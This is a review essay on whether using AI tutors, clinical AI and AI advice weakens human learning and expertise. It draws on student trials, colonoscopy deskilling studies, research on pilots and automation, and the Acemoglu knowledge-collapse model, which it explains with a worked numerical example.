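- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI tutor on pupils revising for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. The pupils with the tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual. However, 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more of these were in the control group, which could have biased the result in either direction.
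- In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classes either used a guided-learning version of Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks or carried on as normal. According to Contractor and Reyes, the classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test without AI.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 randomised trials that compared students who had used AI with students who had never had it, testing both groups without AI. On average, the students who had used AI learned slightly more, scoring 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. The Turkish experiment is one of the 14, and its open chatbot had one of the worst results.

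That average shouldn't reassure anyone much, because many of the trials tested systems that researchers had designed for teaching, or had teachers guiding the students. We can also infer little from it about what a student does alone at home with homework due the next morning.

### What separates gains from losses

The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that gave everyone the same AI but steered some learners towards doing more of the work themselves. In four of the six such experiments that Contractor and Reyes found, the steered learners scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher on a later test. The largest gain came from a trial in which undergraduates used a structured set of prompts to review engineering material with the AI. Students who used the same AI without the prompts learned about as much as students who had only the lecture slides.

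In the other two experiments, steering didn't help. At the Technical University of Munich, students learned no more programming from a tutor designed to support their own work than from ordinary ChatGPT, and neither group learned more than students with no AI. At the University of Nottingham, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT made students less likely to paste in questions but didn't raise their scores. Restricting access can also be unhelpful. In a Berlin trial, students who could consult an AI tutor throughout a session on two economics texts gained 0.34 standard deviations, while those who had to read without it for the first ten minutes gained only 0.13, a gain that could have been due to chance.

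So the effect seems to depend on whether students use the tool to explain things or to do the work for them, not on how restricted it is. The Berlin students had two texts to understand, and an explanation from the tutor helped them do that. The Turkish students had a list of problems with definite answers, which GPT Base could give them. The Middlebury students could have ChatGPT write their essays, but most used it mainly to explain things. Those who had it do the work wrote much better essays than the control group while they had it, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. This comparison is fragile, because only seven students were identified from their conversations as having ChatGPT do the work, while a language model that sorted the same conversations counted 18.

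Observational studies of AI use fit the same pattern. In one that Contractor and Reyes cite, people who asked an AI for hints scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on later problems than people who asked for answers. They chose what to ask for, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, but it agrees with most of the randomised ones.

How long students spend on the work also matters. At Middlebury, students with AI spent almost as long on the task as those without it. They wrote less and read more, so they put the time they saved back into learning. At home, students can stop early. In another study, of Chinese secondary students, AI use lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored the same.

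The effect may also depend on how much the learner already knows. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Experienced lawyers can presumably see why a suggested draft is better than their own, which beginners may not be able to do.

The type of model or subject seems to matter less. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference by academic discipline, length of the intervention, AI platform or model version. That is not strong evidence that no difference exists, and the models it compared, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are now old. Newer agents can finish an assignment from one request. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to do more harm than the chat assistant they studied, because people wouldn't have to think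 about what to ask.

The best predictor of whether AI helps or harms learning is therefore whether learners still do the mental work that the later test requires. Learners tend to gain when they use AI to understand something and then produce the answer themselves. They tend to lose, or at least not gain, when AI produces the answer for them and they move on. There are several exceptions, and nobody can yet predict the result for a particular student or tool with much confidence.

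### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments can't show whether an effect lasts. The Turkish students took their exam in the same session as their practice, and the programmers took their quiz right after the tasks. The Middlebury students' gain had roughly halved after a week, although the decline could be due to chance. In an earlier trial with 69 children learning to program, those who practised with an AI code generator did about as well as the others right afterwards and perhaps slightly better a week later. The support workers had used their assistant for months, but went without it for only a few minutes or hours at a time.

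Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked at a much longer period. They used records from ALEKS, an online platform that teaches and tests mathematics, to compare two kinds of problem. Students can easily copy a word problem into a chatbot, but a problem that requires them to read and move a graph on the screen is much harder to copy. If students were using chatbots to avoid work, they should have started to spend less time on word problems than on graph problems after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

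Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, and didn't detectably change among fifth-graders. In a separate set of college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised but not when supervised, which makes it hard to argue that they had simply become more efficient.

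The researchers then looked at whether students still knew the material. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a word problem right, about 53% now would. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were getting answers from chatbots.

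This is the best evidence so far that using AI outside an experiment has left students knowing less. But nobody assigned students to use AI, and the platform couldn't detect who did. The estimated 25% fall is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Study times and test results also come from separate datasets, so they can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who later got the answers wrong. The test data begin in the summer of 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted schooling. The pandemic could explain the result only if it did more lasting damage to students' performance on word problems than on graph problems. That is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

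The students tested in 2025 were also mostly different from those tested in 2022. The eleven quarters of data show a decline from one group of students to the next, but they can't show whether a student who skipped the work at 17 catches up by 20.

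## Do experienced professionals lose skill when AI does the routine work?

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation could cause experienced operators in industrial control rooms to lose their skills.

Engineers who automate a plant usually leave its operators to watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill that comes from running the plant. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. But this skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be no better than a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something unusual has happened.

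People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching alone could make up for this, since operators come to understand a plant by controlling it and seeing what happens.

A skilled operator can also fail because they don't know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge described operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over manual control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that, so poor performance in an emergency doesn't prove that they have lost skill.

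Her final irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because they give people so few chances to practise. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model a similar problem mathematically. An organisation uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. As the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In one example, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, it catches 99.3% and 21.5%.

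These numbers come from the model's assumptions rather than from data. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because the better checker lowers its expected costs overall.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on professionals who use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of endoscopists' performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

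Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks. Because it ran only on some days, the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

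The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The growths the doctors missed may mainly have been the less dangerous ones. They found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and eight cancers compared with six. But advanced adenomas and cancers are rare, so the study could easily have failed to detect a change.

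The fall may also have been due mostly to a change in the patients rather than the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the fall remained. However, they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come in, so the earlier and later groups could have differed in unrecorded ways.

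On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. In a randomised trial elsewhere, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth. The low rates on days with and without AI could mean that the new patients had fewer adenomas, or that doctors had started searching less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

Chance may also have played a part. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two-thirds of the overall shortfall. A group that starts unusually high will often fall back towards the average without any change in ability, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain why the centres with the highest rates fell furthest. Alternatively, the most careful searchers may have had the most skill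 to lose.

Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI, 648 in three months compared with 795 before. A change in attention is more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking growths for them. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they had started to hurry.

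In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may put less effort into looking for them and more into other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure it. Even if it is true, a patient examined without AI might still get a worse examination. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to give definitive conclusions.

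### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, the odds of finding one were 7% lower at the end than at the start, with a plausible range of 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by about 30%. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

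The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI and in 39.5% with it. After the AI was removed, the rate was 36.3%, but doctors with higher rates did a larger share of the colonoscopies in that phase. Allowing for this, the group's rate was about the same as before AI.

These results conflict with the Polish ones less than they seem to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear over time once the AI has gone. Their trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' results while they had it, either. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

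A Japanese study had conditions closer to the Polish ones. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years. Half of its endoscopy rooms had AI, so doctors kept working with and without it. Their unaided detection rates didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high rates got better. This is evidence against the idea that alternating between the two makes doctors careless. But doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

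Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors in the Japanese study had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that AI might distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed. If the groups did differ, that is also a reason to be cautious about the study's more reassuring results.

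The largest study couldn't show whether doctors had got worse at colonoscopies without AI, because the researchers had no record of which ones had been done with it. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 American veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that didn't. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they didn't. This is encouraging for patients as long as the AI is available.

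Some doctors may search less carefully when they are used to having AI, but these studies give little reason to believe in a lasting loss of skill. In all of them, the AI only points at things on a screen, and the doctor does everything else. An agent that chooses the tests and makes the diagnosis would take away much more of the doctor's practice, and we can't infer from these studies what would happen then.

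### Pilots and the effects of disuse

Gan and Gan review how decades of automation have affected airline pilots' flying. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

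In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precise approach to a runway by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. So a long career may not protect a skill that a pilot has stopped using. But the study compared different pilots with each other, and those who had practised less may have differed in other ways. For example, long-haul pilots make fewer landings than short-haul pilots and may also be older.

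The two studies are consistent if most pilots remain competent at manual control without practice but become less precise. Casner's result also matches broader research on unused skills. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that performance fell further the longer people went without practice, by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. People lost cognitive skills, and skills that depend on accuracy, faster than physical ones.

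This is a bad sign for professions that use AI, because AI mostly takes over cognitive work. But the meta-analysis covered people who had stopped practising a task altogether, often soon after learning it. A doctor with 28 years of experience who still works without AI every other day should lose much less skill.

### Software engineers, accountants and worried doctors

There is less evidence from other professions than some headlines suggest. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reported that reliance on AI was already degrading the abilities of physicians and software engineers. The physicians were the Polish endoscopists, and the engineers were the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which tested whether they acquired a new skill, not whether they lost one they already had.

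The article's best example of skill loss involves an automated accounting system rather than AI. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described a group of accountants who had relied on the system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is much like what Bainbridge predicted, and it followed years of disuse rather than a few months of partial use. But one group of accountants can't show how common the problem is.

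Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that long use of agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They cite studies in which experienced developers felt distant from the code they had to review, and some assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These developers resemble the operator who doesn't know what the plant is doing, and they will probably miss errors, though they may still program as well as they ever did.

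In an American survey that Lenharo cites, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. The endoscopists in the veterans' study seemed less worried. Of the 124 who answered a survey, a quarter worried about relying on the AI too much and nearly 78% liked using it, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Neither survey measured anyone's skill. The Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot didn't notice, so professionals could easily worry too little as well as too much.

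Some lost skills also turn out not to matter much. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, but it shows how Bainbridge's problem could go away if the technology improves enough to handle its own emergencies, although someone still needs the old skill until then.

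### Is lack of practice the cause?

No study has yet shown that experienced professionals got worse solely because AI left them with less practice. Gan and Gan reach the same conclusion about the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation. The Polish doctors' results got worse, but the doctors were still practising, and their patients and workload had also changed. Haslbeck and Hoermann linked performance to practice, but they didn't change how much anyone practised. Research on disuse shows that skills fade when people stop using them, but not how much practice an expert with an AI assistant can give up before their skills fade.

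Researchers could test this by randomly assigning experienced professionals to do different amounts of their work without AI, then later testing everyone on the same cases without it. They would need to retest people after some practice, because a doctor who recovers within a few days was probably just rusty or inattentive. They would also need good records of who practised and how much, which even aviation has lacked. The US Federal Aviation Administration began encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in 2013, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to know how often pilots did so.

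## Why might people stop adding to shared knowledge when AI advice is good?

A community can lose knowledge even if none of its members loses a skill. Knowledge goes out of date, so people have to keep learning to maintain it. If good AI advice makes learning less worthwhile, they may learn too little to replace what goes out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in February 2026. Its conclusions depend on certain assumptions about people and machines, and nobody has yet fitted it to data.

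### How the model works

Each person makes one decision, which depends on two unknown quantities. One represents general knowledge and is the same for everybody. The other represents context-specific knowledge and differs from person to person. The person guesses both, and a guess is right if it falls within one unit of the true value. In the simplest version of the model, the person scores 1 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise.

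The chance that a guess is right depends on the precision of the person's information, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. With precision τ, the chance is

G(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. This gives 68% for a precision of 1 and 95% for a precision of 4. After that there is little left to gain, so someone who already has good information has little reason to get more.

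Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y the precision of one person's information about their own case. The decision succeeds with probability G(X) × G(Y). Y has three sources:

Y = p + re + A.

Here p is what the person knows about the case at the start, e is the effort they put into learning, r is how much each unit of effort teaches them about the case, and A is the precision of the AI's advice. Effort carries a penalty, such as e²/2, that grows by more with each extra unit.

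People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it is worth. If the cost is e²/2, they stop when

G(X) × r × g(p + re + A) = e,

where g is the slope of G. (In full, g(τ) = φ(√τ)/√τ, where φ is the height of the normal curve.) The left side is the value of a little more effort. It rises with X, because the details of a case are useful only to someone who also understands the general principles. It falls as A rises, because the AI has already told the person most of what they would have found out. General knowledge therefore encourages people to learn, and AI advice discourages them.

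The same effort also adds a little to general knowledge. If N people share what they learn, and each unit of effort adds s to the precision of general knowledge, the stock rises from X to X + sNe. Then the world changes and some of that knowledge goes out of date. If the change adds a variance of d, the next period's stock, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + sNe) + d.

Each person has almost no effect on X, so nobody considers this equation when choosing how much effort to make. This is called the learning externality. In the basic model the AI doesn't add to X either, so X depends entirely on how much people still choose to learn.

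### An example with numbers

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Let p, r, s and N all be 1, and let d be 0.1256. Without AI, general knowledge settles at X = 1. People make an effort of 0.144, which raises X to 1.144, and changes in the world then lower it back to 1. People are right about the general question 68% of the time and about their own case 72% of the time, so 49% of their decisions succeed.

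If everyone then gets an AI with a precision of 3, they are immediately right about their own cases 95% of the time, and 65% of their decisions succeed. But they have little left to learn about those cases, so their effort falls by 87%, to 0.018. That is too little to keep general knowledge up to date, so X falls to 0.90 after one period and eventually to 0.29. By then people are right about the general question only 41% of the time, and 39% of their decisions succeed, fewer than before they had AI.

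| | No AI | AI with precision 1 | AI with precision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when the AI arrives | 49% | 58% | 65% |
| Long-run effort | 0.144 | 0.058 | 0.011 |
| Long-run general knowledge (X) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Long-run success | 49% | 49% | 39% |
| Long-run success minus cost of effort | 0.478 | 0.490 | 0.391 |

An AI with a precision of 1 makes people slightly better off in the long run. They succeed about as often as they did without it, but with less effort. In this example the best precision is about 0.6, and people end up worse off than with no AI if the precision is above about 1.4.

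Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds generally, under a mild condition on what people know at the start. Long-run welfare rises with the AI's precision up to some level, which can be zero, and then falls. This is partly because improving advice that is already good makes little difference to decisions, and partly because losing general knowledge hurts more when there is less of it. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the plain-language summary of the paper, calls the best level a "sweet spot". Kallel and El Louadi complain that people on social media have turned this result into the false claim that more precise AI is always worse.

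The welfare result counts only the long run, so it leaves out the roughly dozen periods in the example when people with the more precise AI do better than before. Including those periods would probably make the best precision higher. Because the decline is slow, a study comparing people before and after they got the AI could also find a benefit for a long time, even if the AI would eventually harm them.

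### When decline becomes collapse

In the example, general knowledge shrinks as the AI's advice becomes more precise, but it doesn't vanish at any finite precision. *Knowledge collapse* is a long-run state in which people have stopped learning and general knowledge has vanished. Whether a community can get stuck in that state depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the return to effort falls by 1%. If effort e reduces a person's payoff by e^α/α, the elasticity is 1/(α − 1). The example used e²/2, so its elasticity is 1. Acemoglu and colleagues find that collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity is above 4.

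Suppose the stock of shared knowledge, X, is already close to zero and then halves. Maintaining it takes about a quarter as much effort as before, because there is less knowledge to go out of date. The return to effort falls by about 29%. If the elasticity of effort with respect to its return is 1, effort also falls by about 29%, so people still do more than enough to maintain the stock, and it recovers. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to a quarter, which is exactly what maintenance requires. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, so the stock shrinks further and people have even less reason to learn.

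The number 4 depends on details of the model, such as the bell-shaped errors and the rule for what counts as a right guess. Acemoglu and colleagues also study a version in which people's contribution to general knowledge is proportional to e^β instead of e, which makes the threshold 4/β. If β is 0.5, that contribution shrinks more slowly than effort does, and collapse requires an elasticity above 8.

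If the elasticity is above the threshold and the AI isn't too precise, there is a tipping point in general knowledge. A community that starts above it keeps learning and settles at a high level, while one that starts below it gradually loses all its general knowledge. A more precise AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. Beyond that precision, general knowledge disappears no matter how much the community had at first. Making the AI slightly less precise again might not help, because the community could have fallen below the tipping point by then.

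Effort seems unlikely to be this elastic in most fields. If the elasticity in the example is 5, and the community is about 1,170 times larger so that X still settles at 1 without AI, the tipping point is about 0.27. An AI with a precision of 0.1 would then eventually wipe out all general knowledge, even though it would raise people's chance of being right about their own case only from 68% to 71%. A community ten times larger still would keep its general knowledge only if the AI's precision stayed below about 0.5. People have long had advice about their own cases from consultants, hotlines and symptom-checking websites, some of it probably at least this good, and general knowledge has not collapsed. This is only suggestive, since with other numbers the community's knowledge would be harder to wipe out, but it makes gradual decline look more likely than complete collapse.

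Complete collapse also depends on the assumption that knowledge of one's own case is worth nothing without general knowledge. If it had even a little value on its own, people would always have some reason to learn, so X could get very low but never reach zero.

### Why pooling knowledge helps

In the model, N is the number of people who share what they learn, so it measures a community's *aggregation capacity*, or how well it pools what its members learn separately. If a thousand doctors never talk to each other, each one is a separate community with an N of 1. Forums, professional networks, open repositories and search engines all increase N.

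Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a larger N makes people better off in the long run, as long as general knowledge hasn't collapsed. A larger N makes each person's effort more useful to others, and the richer stock of knowledge gives everyone more reason to learn. Better advice about individual cases also helps people directly, but unlike better pooling, it reduces learning. If the community in the example has the AI with a precision of 3, doubling N raises its long-run success rate from 39% to 47%.

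But pooling has strongly diminishing returns. In large communities, the highest AI precision that avoids collapse grows only with the logarithm of community size, N, so a community would have to grow to roughly the square of its original size to tolerate an AI twice as precise. The best precision also grows with the logarithm of N, and in very large communities it approaches 1/α of the highest precision that avoids collapse. Where collapse is possible, α is below 1.25, so the best precision is more than 80% of the level that would destroy general knowledge, which leaves little room for error in holding AI at its best level.

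The proof also assumes that pooling passes on what people learned without distorting it. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied what happens when an AI does the pooling by training on people's beliefs. If the AI updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across a wide range of situations. Local systems trained on data about one topic reliably improve learning, but replacing several of them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. This is a problem for the idea that chatbots can replace forums and journals, since a few very large models now answer questions about almost everything.

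The economist Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, accepts the model's mechanism and thinks markets make the problem worse. In Fetzer's view, finance, advertising and online platforms already reward predicting things about individuals much more than checking claims, repeating studies or building common knowledge. Fetzer wants universities, public agencies and groups of validators to do more of this checking and building, which in the model would raise aggregation capacity. Fetzer also suggests that Britain has already suffered some knowledge collapse in its skilled trades, but offers no measurements to support this.

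### What if machines add general knowledge?

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the assumption most vulnerable to evidence. They point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, whose predictions any biologist can use. They add that AI can help people share more of what they learn, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report. In the model, this would raise s, the amount each unit of effort adds to general knowledge.

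Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In one extension, AI-generated data adds a fixed amount of precision to general knowledge in every period, even if people do nothing. General knowledge can then never reach zero, but more precise advice still makes people learn less and lowers the stock of it. The Stone Center summary concludes that public knowledge will erode unless the machines' own contribution is very strong.

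That conclusion is right about erosion, but people can be just as well off with less general knowledge. In the example where the AI has a precision of 3, machines would have to add about 0.125 per period, or 87% of what people used to add, to keep X at 1. But they would need to add only about 0.017, or 12%, to bring the long-run success rate back to 49% and remove the long-run harm. General knowledge would still fall by about half, but better knowledge of individual cases would make up for it, and people would make far less effort.

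How much machines contribute varies by field. Acemoglu and colleagues expected AI-generated data to work best where a computer can check the result, as in games, the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, and formal proofs. The AI-written proofs of 2026 fit this expectation, and because of them the basic model no longer describes mathematics. The model was never a natural fit, because a proof isn't advice about one person's situation. A mathematician who gets a proof from a machine can publish it for everyone, so the distinction between private and public knowledge, which the model depends on, mostly disappears. Mathematicians may still understand less of what their field has proved, which X doesn't measure.

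The basic model still describes much of medicine reasonably well. No proof checker can confirm that a new treatment works, and the first signs of a new disease appear in patients. An agent that sees thousands of patients might notice those signs sooner than any doctor, but other people benefit only if someone collects the cases, checks them and publishes the result.

Economics may be closer to medicine than to mathematics. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), recorded in July, Acemoglu said that economists were mostly using AI to save labour. He knew of nobody, himself included, who was using it to generate ideas they couldn't otherwise have had. This is one economist's impression from before the autumn's proofs, but it is a fair reason not to assume that discoveries in mathematics will soon spread to every other field.

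A second extension lets AI improve pooling as well as advice. Aggregation capacity becomes

N = N₀ + exp(ηA),

where N₀ is the capacity without AI's help and η measures how fast pooling improves as the AI becomes more precise. If η is less than half the elasticity of effort, general knowledge still shrinks towards zero as the AI approaches perfection. With an elasticity of 1, each extra unit of precision would have to multiply this AI-driven part of N by more than 1.65 to prevent that. With an elasticity of 5, it would have to multiply it by more than 12. Pooling can't keep growing like this, because a community can't pool more than everyone in the world has learned. So better pooling by AI could delay the decline for a long time, but it couldn't offset ever more precise advice indefinitely.

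### How sharply would people cut back?

Whether collapse is possible depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary a lot between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, and may be legally liable for mistakes, so they may keep learning even when AI gives good answers. People whose effort nobody monitors, and who learn only to finish a task, may cut back much more. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that professional standards, such as the required years of medical training, can make effort less elastic. But training requirements mostly apply at the start of a career, and in the model general knowledge also depends on what people learn afterwards, because the world keeps changing.

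Kallel and El Louadi propose to estimate the elasticity by comparing groups that get AI at different times. But they define it as how strongly effort responds to the AI's accuracy, while the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its return. In the example, effort fell by 87% when the AI arrived, yet the elasticity with respect to the return was only 1, because the return had also fallen by 87%. If researchers find that people learn much less once they have AI, they will have good evidence of decline, but they can't infer that collapse is possible unless they also know how much the return to learning fell.

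The evidence on students is mixed. They seem to rush maths problems they can paste into a chatbot, but the Middlebury students who had AI hardly cut their working time. Both results are weak evidence about experienced professionals, who are more likely to discover something others don't already know.

The effect also depends on what people use AI for. *Second-Handedness, AI and the Production and Use of Knowledge in Society* (2026), a post on an applied econometrics blog, argues that AI will do little harm to learning if people use it for chores, such as checking that a form is complete. This seems right, since people learn little from such chores and have nothing to share afterwards. But the argument is less reassuring now that AI agents do whole projects.

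### Where the saved effort goes

People in the model can only put their effort into learning, so they make less effort when AI makes learning less worthwhile. In reality, a doctor who saves an hour on a diagnosis might spend it on research. Kallel and El Louadi point out that studies of customer-support workers and professional writers found that AI saved them time, but didn't measure whether they used that time in ways that add to public knowledge.

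In the model, people get no reward for adding to general knowledge, so they wouldn't choose to spend spare time on it. Curiosity, reputation or a salary would have to motivate them. These motives are real, and they are why universities exist, but AI doesn't automatically strengthen them.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, similarly objects that everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period, so nobody has the job of looking after knowledge. Real communities include older people who spend much of their time passing on what they know, for reasons that don't depend on what AI can do for them. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help in raising children may explain why humans live so long after they can no longer have children. She wants experienced practitioners in medicine, law, engineering and education to be paid to check and correct what AI systems produce.

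Dedicated teachers and researchers have the same mathematical effect as AI-generated data. They add to general knowledge in every period, so it can't fall to zero. In the example, restoring long-run success to 49% would again take only 12% of the community's original contribution. A small contribution from them therefore seems enough to protect against the harm in the model. But they would have to keep learning new things, not just pass on old knowledge, because the stock shrinks when the world changes rather than when people forget. The community would also have to replace them when they retire, and the model doesn't include the training of new experts.

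Another complaint is that the model has no room for new kinds of knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite commentaries in which Cordasco and Galiani argue that people and machines together may develop forms of intelligence that don't yet have a name. Kallel and El Louadi suggest separating facts and procedures, which AI can easily supply, from understanding causes and knowing how to judge a machine's answer. People might lose some of the first kind and gain more of the second. But nobody has shown that this is happening, and people may need to practise the first kind to acquire the second.

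### Would the AI get worse too?

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI's precision is a fixed number that doesn't depend on general knowledge, so its advice about a particular case stays just as precise while people lose the understanding they need to use it. Kallel and El Louadi describe a feedback loop in which shrinking human knowledge makes the AI's advice less reliable. They call this the model's most distinctive prediction, but the original equations don't include that loop. If AI systems don't get worse over the next twenty years, that won't be evidence against the original model.

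If AI advice did get worse, the damage might be limited, because people would have more reason to learn again. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models a similar loop, in which AI first displaces workers, then AI-made data lowers the quality of what later systems learn from, and some of the displacement reverses. So assuming that AI advice stays equally precise, though it seems generous to AI, may overstate the loss of human knowledge.

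Other models produce tipping points through different mechanisms. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people build up their capacity to adapt by exploring, and AI replaces some of that exploration. Below a critical amount of AI assistance, people with enough capacity can maintain it, while those below a minimum lose all of it. Above that amount of assistance, everyone loses all of it. This suggests that tipping points don't depend on one particular set of equations. But both models assume that AI replaces the activity that builds knowledge, so their agreement isn't evidence for that assumption.

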